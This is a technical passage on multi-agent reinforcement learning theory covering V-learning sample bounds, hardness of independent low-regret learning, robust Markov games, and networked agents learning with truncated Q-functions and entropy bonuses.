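| 2 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^7 | 5 × 10^5 |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^7 | 5 × 10^5 |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^7 | 5 × 10^5 |

V-learning's bound depends only logarithmically on the number of agents. Finding a correlated equilibrium, the stricter notion, multiplies the bound by another factor of A.

With two players and few actions, storing joint-action values can still reduce the number of steps needed. In a zero-sum game with H = 10 and five actions each, the bound on steps for Li and colleagues' version of Nash-Q is 20 times lower than V-learning's. But their bound applies only after about S·A_1·A_2·H^10 steps, which is 2.5 × 10^13 with 100 states. V-learning needs fewer steps than that unless ε is below about 0.005, so on these bounds Nash-Q has the advantage in small games only when the agents need a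 very precise answer.

V-learning's bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of H². The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Q-FTRL, a method whose bound depends on the sum of the action counts and is the best possible for two-player zero-sum games. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2024) reports that Q-FTRL needs H^4·S·(A_1 + ... + A_n)/ε² steps to find a coarse correlated equilibrium. Q-FTRL requires a simulator that can start from any state, while V-learning's agents have to reach each state by playing. The monograph conjectures that the lower bound, which contains only the largest action count, is achievable.

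### What V-learning requires

V-learning's guarantee applies when every agent runs the algorithm. Otherwise, the replay could leave one agent with little to gain by deviating while another had much to gain. The theorem also does not ensure that an agent will do well against an arbitrary opponent, and Bai and colleagues give a reason why such a guarantee is out of reach. A fixed opponent whose policy depends only on the current state is easy to learn against, as in the phased methods. But an opponent that remembers the episode can follow a hidden parity rule, choosing its action by whether a secret selection of past events contains an even or odd number of ones, and occasionally breaking the rule. Computer scientists believe that no fast method can recover such a rule from examples, and some encryption schemes depend on this.

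Every agent must also see the full state, because it keeps a separate value and bandit algorithm for each state. Agents that see only parts of the state may form inconsistent beliefs about it. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* notes this problem when discussing earlier results whose complexity grows exponentially with the number of players.

When two players have opposed interests, the result is a Nash equilibrium, and each player can replay its own record with its own random draws. In other games the result is only a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium, which for a team may be a poor outcome, like (b, b) in the climbing game. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes that finding a Nash equilibrium can in general take a number of samples exponential in the number of agents, so no learning rule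 could extend the Nash guarantee to all games.

In these other games, the agents must draw the same past episodes during replay. They can train without communication, but before they act, someone must send them all the same random seed. Since they all see the same states, the shared seed gives them the same draws at every step.

The agents also have to store their past policies. In the example above, an agent that stored its complete policy after each of 5 × 10^7 episodes would need about a terabyte. Storing only the probabilities that changed would reduce this to about 10 gigabytes. For two-player zero-sum games, Jin and colleagues give a version in which state values never rise and the result is a single ordinary policy, a weighted average of the past probabilities in each state. At the end, the players have to tell each other when their state values last fell.

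### Low regret for whole policies

In a one-state game, agents can learn an equilibrium while earning good rewards. If each keeps its regret low, the average of their actual play is already a coarse correlated equilibrium, without a replay or a shared seed. Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) asked in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* whether agents could also do this in games with several states. Regret here compares an agent's rewards over T episodes with those of the best single policy it could have followed in every episode, including policies that remember earlier steps.

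Memory can raise a player's reward even in a game with a single state and two steps, as an example from Foster and colleagues shows. At step 1, player 2 chooses action 1 or 2 at random, and at step 2 it repeats that choice. Player 1 receives ½ at step 1 if player 2 chose action 1, and ½ at step 2 if it matches player 2's action. Any policy without memory earns ½ on average. But player 1 can infer player 2's choice from its own first reward, without observing the action, and match it at step 2 to earn ¾ on average.

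Foster and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can give every agent low regret of this kind when the agents choose their strategies independently in each episode. There are three versions of the result:

- With two players whose policies depend only on the current state and step, there is no polynomial-time algorithm unless every problem in PPAD, the class that contains the search for a Nash equilibrium, has one.
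- With three players and policies that may use memory, the same holds under a slightly stronger assumption.
- With many players and unknown rules, the algorithm needs a number of queries to the game that grows exponentially with the number of players, however much computing power it has.

The proof for two players uses low regret to find a Nash equilibrium. It repeats an arbitrary one-shot game many times within an episode, with a state that records the last pair of actions. Suppose an algorithm has produced a list of policy pairs, one for each episode, that leaves both players with low regret. If a pair is drawn from the list at random, a player with memory can watch the opening moves and soon predict its opponent almost as well as if it knew which pair had been drawn. It can then play a best response. If none of the pairs ever played close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, best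 responses would earn at least one player much more than it had before, so its regret could not have been low. Some pair in the list must therefore be close to a Nash equilibrium in some state, and checking every pair will find it.

If policies can use memory, the opponents could punish a player that starts to deviate, and the argument would fail. Foster and colleagues add a player who advises another and earns whatever that player would gain by following the advice. Punishment does not work on the adviser, because it can always secure a reward of at least 0. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for two players with memory.

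These results also apply to a central controller that knows the game's rules and commands all the agents. Letting the agents see each other's actions would therefore not remove the obstacle.

### Why both results hold

V-learning finds a coarse correlated equilibrium efficiently, but it does not give the agents low regret while they learn. Foster and colleagues' theorem implies that it cannot, under the same assumption about PPAD. Their proof covers equilibria given as a reasonably short list of independent policies. V-learning's replay makes a new draw at every step, and the only list Foster and colleagues derive for it has up to K^(KHS+1) entries after K episodes. For 100 episodes with two states and two steps, that is up to 10^802 entries.

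Foster and colleagues note that agents can have low regret if they share a source of random numbers. Out of a million episodes, they could use 10,000 for V-learning and run the replay in the other 990,000. Over T episodes, the regret then grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Agents can thus ignore each other's actions while learning, but they need a common signal when they act.

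*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* examines what agents can learn without a signal, when they share no random numbers during learning or afterwards. Under a stronger assumption about how hard PPAD is, the paper rules out polynomial-time algorithms that find high-accuracy equilibria as short lists, for every fixed discount factor. It also gives an algorithm that comes fairly close to this limit. In games with H steps, the error after T episodes is proportional to T^(−3/(3H+1)) if each agent learns the exact values of its own actions after every episode. Halving the error takes about five times as many episodes when H = 2, but about 1,300 times as many when H = 10. With discounting, the agents can ignore distant rewards, so the resources needed grow faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but slower than exponentially.

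D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask instead what standard learning rules achieve when their policies never settle. They prove that the record of states and policies approaches a weaker kind of equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a past set of policies is drawn at random, then a state that those policies would visit. An agent that sees the state, but not which policies were drawn, cannot gain by choosing another action there and then returning to its drawn policy. This rules out profitable changes at a single step, but not profitable longer plans like that of the player who inferred its opponent's choice.

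In one of their examples, two players can pay to improve a poor state, and each prefers to invest only if the other invests with probability below ½. In the ordinary equilibria, either one player invests or both invest with probability ½. The weaker notion also allows each player to invest a third of the time on average, if in half the record player 1 invests with probability ⅔ and player 2 never invests, and in the other half they swap roles.

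D'Andrea and Light prove their result for two kinds of learner that need different information. The first learns continuously and observes everyone's actions, but not their policies or rewards. The second plays separate episodes, keeps its policy fixed during each, and observes only the states and its own actions and rewards. The second learner's expected error falls at least as fast as one over the cube root of the number of episodes. If each agent has only a small influence on the next state, as in traffic routing with many drivers, the average behaviour of both kinds of learner is close to a usual coarse correlated equilibrium.

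### Large state spaces

V-learning averages over repeated visits to the same state, so it is little use when agents almost never see a state twice. Wang, Liu and colleagues replace the table with a linear approximation, in which each agent's value for its own action is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action. In each round, the agents collect data by replaying a random mixture of all their earlier policies, then work backwards from the last step. At each step, they find an approximate equilibrium with regret-minimising algorithms, then estimate the state values needed for the step before it. This produces a coarse correlated equilibrium that depends only on the current state and step, so agents need not replay a chain of past visits.

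The method of Shi and colleagues needs on the order of d^4·H^6·A^5/ε² samples. With five actions per agent, A^5 is 3,125, the number of joint actions of five agents, so the advantage over joint-action methods appears only in larger groups. Cui and co-workers published a method at the same time that needs a number of samples growing only logarithmically with A, but as 1/ε^4 with the error ε. Both methods assume that the features can represent the values that arise during learning. Wang and colleagues warn that this assumption should be required only for a limited set of policies, because requiring it for all policies makes the problem little different from one where the values are stored in a table.

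*Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games (2026)* applies V-learning to games in which an agent's reward depends on its own action and a summary of the others' actions, such as total demand. Its bound on the number of episodes needed has the same form as V-learning's bound for general games, so the extra structure has not yet reduced that number.

### Games whose rules may change

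Agents trained in a simulator may later face slightly different rules. In a robust Markov game, each agent maximises its reward under the worst change in the transition probabilities within a set limit. The usual definition applies the worst change separately to each joint action, and for some years every known method needed a number of samples that grew with the product of the agents' action counts.

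An example shows why the agent's own experience is no longer enough. The next state is either good, worth 10, or bad, worth 0. For each pair of actions, the rules may shift up to 0.2 of the probability from the good state to the bad one. Agent 1 takes an action while agent 2 plays left or right with equal probability. In game 1, left always leads to the good state and right to the bad one. In game 2, both lead to the good state half the time. Agent 1 reaches the good state half the time in both games, so it cannot tell them apart from its own experience. But its worst-case value is (8 + 0)/2 = 4 in game 1 and (3 + 3)/2 = 3 in game 2.

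Shi and colleagues avoid the difficulty by changing the definition. They apply the worst change to the average transition that an agent faces given the others' strategies, which gives 3 in both games. They argue that this is closer to how people deal with uncertainty about others. With a simulator, their method finds a robust coarse correlated equilibrium using a number of samples proportional to the sum of the action counts, though that number grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games (2026)* uses the same kind of definition for very large state spaces and also covers agents that learn by playing, without a simulator.

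In November, Wang (2026) presented an algorithm that keeps the usual definition, in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. It needs about S·A·H^5·D^4/ε^4 samples, where A is the largest individual action count and D is the largest value of min(H, 1/permitted change) across agents. With H = 10 and a permitted change of 0.2, D is 5 and D^4 is 625. The result assumes known rewards and a simulator of the original rules.

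## To November 2026: observing only the neighbours' states and actions

V-learning removes the need to see other agents' actions, but each agent must still see the full state. In a road network or a power grid, an agent usually sees only what happens near it. It could keep a Q-table that covers only its own and its neighbours' states and actions, but this can fail even in a game with a single state.

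### Three agents in a line

Agents 1, 2 and 3 stand in a line, and each sees only the actions of the agents next to it. In every round, each agent chooses A or B. Agent 1 earns 10 if its action matches agent 3's and nothing otherwise. Agent 2's action has no effect on agent 1's reward, but it is the only other action agent 1 sees, so agent 1 learns four values, Q_1(a_1, a_2). They depend on how agent 3 behaves:

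| Agent 1's action | Agent 2's action | Value if agent 3 plays A 70% of the time | Value if agent 3 copies agent 2 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 7 | 9 |
| A | B | 7 | 1 |
| B | A | 3 | 1 |
| B | B | 3 | 9 |

In the first case, agent 1 has the same values as an independent learner, stored twice. The moving-target problem therefore remains, although agent 1 has recorded everything its neighbour did.

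In the second case, agent 1's table looks like that of an agent rewarded for matching agent 2. This can happen even if agent 3 does not deliberately copy agent 2. If agents 2 and 3 both play A for the first half of training and B for the second half, agent 1 receives a reward of 10 every time it matches agent 2.

These values predict agent 1's reward correctly as long as agents 2 and 3 keep moving together. If agent 2 then settles on A while agent 3 starts choosing at random, agent 1 expects 9 from playing A and receives 5 on average. An agent that saw all three actions would keep eight values, from which it could tell that only agent 3 matters.

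### The value of the next state

When the game has several states, agent 1's target also needs a value for the next state. Suppose the next state is the matching game, and agent 3 has played A 70% of the time there. The largest entry in agent 1's table is 7. With the full joint-action values, friend-Q would value the state at 10, and minimax-Q would value it at 5, which agent 1 can guarantee by choosing at random. The Nash value can be 10 if agent 3 also wants to match, and is 5 if agent 3 wants to differ. Agent 1 cannot work out any of these values from its four averages, because it doesn't see agent 3's actions or rewards.

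Agent 1 cannot reliably predict agent 2's next action either, since agent 2's best choice may depend on agent 3. Coordination graphs handle this by passing messages along the links until the effects of distant payoffs have reached every agent. Without messages, an agent that maximises over its own small table assumes that its neighbours can take whichever actions are best for it. Agent 2's next state may also depend on agent 3's current state, which agent 1 does not observe, so the same observation can lead to different outcomes.

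### When only the rewards are missing

Neighbours can make up for missing information most easily when only rewards are missing. *QD-Learning* (Kar, Moura and Poor, 2012) studies a network of agents that all respond to one remote controller. Each agent sees the global state and the controller's action but only its own cost. The aim is to find the controller's policy with the lowest average cost across all agents. In one example, the agents are temperature sensors spread through a building and the controller is the thermostat.

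Each agent knows which entry to update because it sees the state and the action. It can also use the minimum over actions for the next state, because a single controller chooses the action. It lacks only the other agents' costs. Each update therefore moves the agent's estimates towards both its neighbours' estimates and a target built from its own cost.

Suppose heating a building causes agent 1 no discomfort and agent 2 a discomfort of 3, while leaving the heating off causes agent 1 a discomfort of 4 and agent 2 none. On its own, agent 2 would learn that the heating should stay off. The average discomfort is 1.5 with heating and 2 without, so agents that pool their estimates both learn that it should be on. Kar and colleagues prove that every agent's values converge to the correct network-wide values with probability 1, even if communication links come and go, provided the network is connected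 on average.

The method does not cover agents that choose their own actions or see only part of the state. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (2018) lets agents choose their own actions. It notes that standard methods can hardly maximise the network's average reward if each agent has only its own reward and action, because the reward depends on everyone's actions. Its agents share information over a network while they learn, but they still observe the global state.

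### Influence travels one link per step

In many systems, distant agents affect each other only through the agents in between. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) uses this to justify ignoring distant agents. In the paper's model, each agent has a local state, and a network links agents that directly affect each other. An agent's next state depends on its own state and action and on its neighbours' current states. Its reward depends on its own state and action, and the team tries to maximise the average of all the agents' discounted rewards.

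In one of Qu, Wierman and Li's examples, an epidemic, a person's chance of infection depends on how many neighbours are infected and on the person's own protective measures. In another, wireless users who share an access point block each other if they transmit at the same time, so an agent's reward and next state also depend on its neighbours' actions. They say their analysis extends to such cases.

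The earlier example of three agents in a line does not fit this model, because agent 3 directly affects agent 1's reward but has no link to agent 1. If the links represented influence instead of who can see whom, agents 1 and 3 would be neighbours. A designer who builds the network from communication links may leave out such an influence, in which case the argument for ignoring distant agents fails.

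Suppose every agent follows a fixed local policy, a rule of action that depends only on its own state. Let Q_i(s, **a**) be the discounted reward that agent i itself expects after the agents start in state s and take joint action **a**. Compare two starting points that agree on the states and actions of all agents within k links of agent i but differ beyond them:

1. At step 0, agent i has the same state and action in both cases, so it receives the same reward.
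2. At step 1, its state depends on its neighbours' starting states. At step 2, it depends on agents up to two links away, and so on.
3. Up to step k, agent i's expected reward is therefore the same in both cases.
4. From step k + 1 onwards, its expected rewards may differ, but by no more than r per step, where r is the largest possible reward and the smallest is 0.

Adding up the discounted differences gives

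|Q_i(s, **a**) − Q_i(s', **a**')| ≤ γ^(k+1) r + γ^(k+2) r + ... = γ^(k+1) r / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and r = 1, no value can exceed 10, and the bound falls as follows:

| Radius k | Largest possible difference | Agents within k links on a line | Agents within k links on a square grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 21 | 221 |
| 43 | 0.1 | 87 | 3,785 |

Qu, Wierman and Li use the bound to justify a truncated Q-function, which uses only the states and actions inside an agent's neighbourhood. Each entry is a weighted average of the full Q-values that share those local states and actions, with weights that reflect how often the distant agents are in each situation. These full values differ from each other by at most the bound, so their average is within the bound of each of them, whatever the weights.

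The saving depends on the discount factor γ. If each agent has two states and two actions, a table covering 21 agents has 4.4 trillion entries, and with γ = 0.9 its values may still be off by nearly a third of the largest possible value. With γ = 0.7, the error for the same table is at most 0.07, and the largest possible value is 3.3.

### Weakly coupled agents

The bound accounts only for the delay before a distant agent's influence arrives, and allows that influence to be total. If each link passes on only part of a disturbance, the effect also weakens with distance. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (Qu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) measures agent j's influence on agent i as the largest change that j's current state can make to the probabilities of i's next state. If a machine breaks down with probability 0.1 beside a working machine and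 0.2 beside a broken one, its neighbour's influence is 0.1.

For each agent, they add up the influence of all its neighbours and that of its own state and action. If the total is at most ρ, with ρ below 1, for every agent, the bound becomes

(γρ)^(k+1) r / (1 − γρ)

With γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, this is below 0.1 at a radius of 3, which covers seven agents on a line instead of 87.

Many systems do not meet this condition. A robot whose chosen move fully determines its next position has an influence of 1 on itself, so the total cannot be below 1 even if its neighbours have almost no influence. Qu, Wierman and Li also show faster decay when the probabilities of an agent's own states and actions quickly settle to the same values from any starting point.

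Engineers often care about the long-run average reward, such as the throughput of a communication network, rather than a discounted total. Without discounting, the time that distant agents' influence takes to arrive no longer reduces it. Qu, Lin and colleagues show that such networks can encode NP-hard problems like graph colouring, so there must be networks where influence does not fade with distance. It does fade under their condition on ρ, and it also faded in most of the random networks they tested numerically.

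### Why the bound does not cover Q-learning's maximum

The derivation assumed that each agent acts on its own state alone, so influence could spread only through state changes. But Q-learning values the next state by its best joint action, which can depend on every agent's state. In the four-agent chain, agent 1's best action depended on payoffs between agents 3 and 4. This influence crosses the whole network in a single step, so the argument about links and delays does not apply.

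The guarantee therefore concerns the values of fixed local policies. Qu, Wierman and Li point out that it is not straightforward to keep policies local in an algorithm like Q-learning. Their own algorithm, Scalable Actor Critic, first holds all policies fixed and learns their values with an update that has no maximum:

Q_i(s_N, **a**_N) ← (1 − α) Q_i(s_N, **a**_N) + α [ r_i + γ Q_i(s'_N, **a**'_N) ]

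Here s_N and **a**_N are the states and actions of the agents within k links of agent i, and **a**'_N are the actions those agents actually take next. Each agent then updates its policy with a small gradient step, and the cycle repeats.

To estimate the gradient, agent i adds up the truncated values of all agents within k links. It can leave out the others because their tables do not contain its action, so their values don't help it compare its options.

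During training, each agent needs the states, actions and value estimates of the agents within k links. After training, it acts on its own state and needs no communication. With k = 0, each agent is an independent learner.

The guarantee for the learned table is much weaker than the bound for a truncated Q-function. The update treats the neighbourhood as if it were the whole system, and the resulting errors feed into later targets. After enough data, the remaining error is at most

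2γ^(k+1) r / (1 − γ)³

which for γ = 0.9 and r = 1 does not fall below 1 until k reaches 72. With the faster decay from ρ = 0.5, a radius of 7 is enough. The amount of data needed also grows with the number of combinations of states and actions in the largest neighbourhood. If every agent has a link to every other, a radius of 1 covers the whole system and the method saves nothing.

In experiments, much smaller neighbourhoods worked. Qu, Wierman and Li tested a line of eight agents with γ = 0.7. Only the first agent could earn a reward, and it needed all the others to pass a good state along to it. Most of the improvement came from raising k from 0 to 1. The gap to the best possible reward kept shrinking up to about k = 4, after which the larger tables became too hard to learn. In a simulated wireless network with 36 users, radii of 1 and 2 beat independent learning, and 2 was only slightly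 better than 1.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Networked Systems* (2020) extends the method to networks whose links change at random at every step. A disturbance can then travel far in a single step, so the step-by-step argument no longer holds exactly. If the chance of a link falls exponentially with distance, a weaker form of decay still holds and a similar algorithm works. Each agent still needs the states and actions within k links, and its memory use grows exponentially with the size of the largest neighbourhood. Qu, Wierman and Li describe arbitrarily changing networks as an open problem.

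### Choosing the radius

A designer can replace the table with a weighted sum of a fixed number of features of the neighbourhood. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) separates the resulting error into two parts. The error from ignoring distant agents shrinks as the radius grows, but the error from the features may grow because the same number of features has to describe more agents.

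They tested this on simulated maintenance units. Each unit is either healthy or unhealthy and decides at every step whether to intervene. Its reward is higher when it is healthy and lower when it intervenes. Its next state depends on its own state and action, and on its neighbours' health and previous actions. The units formed lines of 8 to 64 or square grids of 9 to 64. The researchers varied the radius from 0 to 3 and the number of features from 4 to 64, and trained for 3,000 steps.

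With 16 features, agents on a line earned 0.676 per step at a radius of 1 but 0.392 at a radius of 3. On the grids, agents earned about 0.058 at radii of 2 and 3. With 32 features on lines, or 64 on grids, agents earned about 0.676 at every radius from 1 to 3.

A table did worse than the best features at every radius, earning at most 0.369 on lines and about 0.058 on grids. Each unit has eight combinations of health, previous action and current action, so a table has 2.1 million entries at radius 3 on a line and 550 billion at radius 2 on a grid. The agents could visit only a tiny fraction of these entries in 3,000 steps.

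No radius above 1 beat a radius of 1 in these results. The experiment therefore shows the drawbacks of a larger neighbourhood, but not its possible benefits in a system where distant agents matter more. The short training also put large tables at a disadvantage, and they might have caught up with more data.

### Where local learning can stop

The guarantees for Scalable Actor Critic are that learning gets close to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero and no small change to the policies seems to help. For a single agent that sees the whole state, such a point is optimal under standard conditions. Zhang, Shi and colleagues give two examples in which several agents have separate policies and a stationary point is not optimal.

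In the first, two agents see everything and share one reward:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | 0 | 1 |

If agent 1 plays a with probability p and agent 2 with probability q, the average reward is

J(p, q) = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq

When agent 1 raises p slightly, the reward changes at the rate 3q − 1, which is negative if q is below 1/3. The same holds for agent 2 with p and q swapped. If both probabilities start below 1/3, each agent lowers its own until both always play b, for a reward of 1, although they could get 2. Small errors in the gradient do not change this outcome, because near this point the updates move both agents back to it.

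A central controller that chose the probabilities of the four joint actions directly would not get stuck, because it could always gain by shifting probability to (a, a). The agents can get stuck because each can change only its own half of the joint action, as in the climbing game.

This example has a single state and rewards that depend on both agents' actions, so Zhang, Shi and colleagues also built a version that follows all the rules of the network model. Each agent can wait in a safe state for a reward of 1 per step, or move to a second state with no reward. If both are in the second state, each has a 90% chance of moving on to a third state that gives a reward of 10. Always moving averages about 6.18 per step for the pair, and always waiting averages about 1.87. They prove that if both agents start by moving rarely enough, exact gradient steps lead them to stop moving altogether. An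 agent that moves alone loses its safe reward every time, but the two can meet in the second state only if both move, so if each moves 1% of the time, the benefit is on the order of 0.01 × 0.01.

The second example concerns what an agent can see when it acts. Agent 2 has three positions, left, middle and right, and makes no choices of its own. Agent 1 pushes it one place left or right at each step, and agent 2 stays where it is if it is already at that end. The team earns 1 whenever agent 2 is at either end and 0 when it is in the middle. Agent 1 cannot see agent 2's position, so its policy is a single probability p of pushing left. The average reward is

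J(p) = 1 − 1 / (1 + p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)/p)

At p = 1/2 this is 2/3 and the gradient is zero. At p = 1/4 it is 10/13, or about 0.77.

Pushing left is better than average by 1/3 when agent 2 is at the left end, worse by 1/3 when it is at the right end, and no different in the middle. At p = 1/2, agent 2 spends a third of its time in each position, so these differences cancel and the gradient is zero. Giving agent 1 the exact Q-values of the whole system during the update would not change this, because agent 1 still could not see agent 2's position when it acts and would have to use the same probability in all three cases.

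This example is a weaker trap for learning than the first. The policy p = 1/2 is the worst one agent 1 could have, and the reward rises towards 1 as p approaches 0 or 1. An agent that starts with even probabilities and follows the exact gradient will stay there forever, but if its gradient estimates contain any noise, it will drift off this point and then improve steadily. The example proves that a zero gradient does not guarantee even that each agent is doing its best given the others, but it does not show that learning from samples would stop there.

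### Rewarding randomness

Zhang, Shi and colleagues propose removing such traps with a bonus for random behaviour. The bonus is proportional to the entropy of each agent's policy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when the agent always takes the same action and largest when it takes all its actions equally often. The weight of each local state in the bonus is fixed in advance and does not depend on how often the agent visits that state.

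In the coordination example, the plain reward has two peaks, one at each corner where the agents match. Adding the bonus bends the whole surface downwards, and once its weight exceeds 0.75, only one peak is left. Gradient steps then lead there from any starting point, but the agents no longer play to maximise the reward alone:

| Weight of the bonus | Probability of a at the peak | Average reward there, without the bonus |
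|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

With a weight of 2, the agents earn less than the 1 they would earn in the trap. A designer could switch the bonus off once they reach the peak. Both probabilities are above 1/3 by then, so ordinary gradient steps would lead them to (a, a). This works because nearly random play happens to be a good starting point here, but in the climbing game, agents that start from random play move away from the best joint action.

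For general networks, Zhang, Shi and colleagues prove that the agents converge to the best policies for the reward plus the bonus, up to errors from the features and from ignoring distant agents. The proof requires that the bonus outweigh the curvature of the reward everywhere and that every action keep at least a minimum probability throughout learning. It also requires influence to fade with distance, which the paper ensures by assuming that the coupling ρ is below 1. The researchers call the bonus a remedy, not a universal fix.

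An earlier method uses an entropy bonus and also lets agents see more when they act. In localized policy iteration, by Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, each agent's policy depends on the states of all agents within k links. An agent learns a truncated Q-function for the current policies, usually over a wider neighbourhood of radius β. It then adds up the truncated values of the agents within k links, averages over their likely actions, and shifts its probabilities towards the actions that score best. To do so, it has to receive

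- the states and actions of all agents within β links, while it collects data;
- the current policies and truncated Q-functions of all agents within k links, while it improves its policy;
- the states of all agents within k links, whenever it acts.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues compare the result with the best policy that a central controller that sees the whole state could find. The gap shrinks as a power of 1/k, more slowly than the truncation error, which decays exponentially. Their theorem was the first to bound this gap for such networks, and it rules out the kind of trap in the coordination example.

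The conditions are severe, requiring a discount factor below 0.8, a total influence on each agent below 1/2, and a very large entropy bonus. With γ = 0.7, two actions per agent and rewards of at most 1, the weight of the bonus has to be about 3,300 for the gap to shrink in proportion to 1/k. With two agents, the best policy for the combined objective then gives an agent's two actions probabilities that differ by at most about 0.06%, whatever the other agent is doing, and the limit is even lower in larger groups. Under these conditions, an agent loses little by ignoring distant states because it hardly responds to any state.

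Learning may also require a much larger neighbourhood than acting. In the same example, with the agents in a line, the theorem's settings require a Q-function that covers 40 links to train a policy that uses information from at most one link away.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues think the limit on the discount factor is an artefact of their proof, but some limits on the coupling and the bonus are hard to avoid. Their algorithm also performed well outside the theorem's conditions in a simulated spreading process where the best policy depends on every agent's state.
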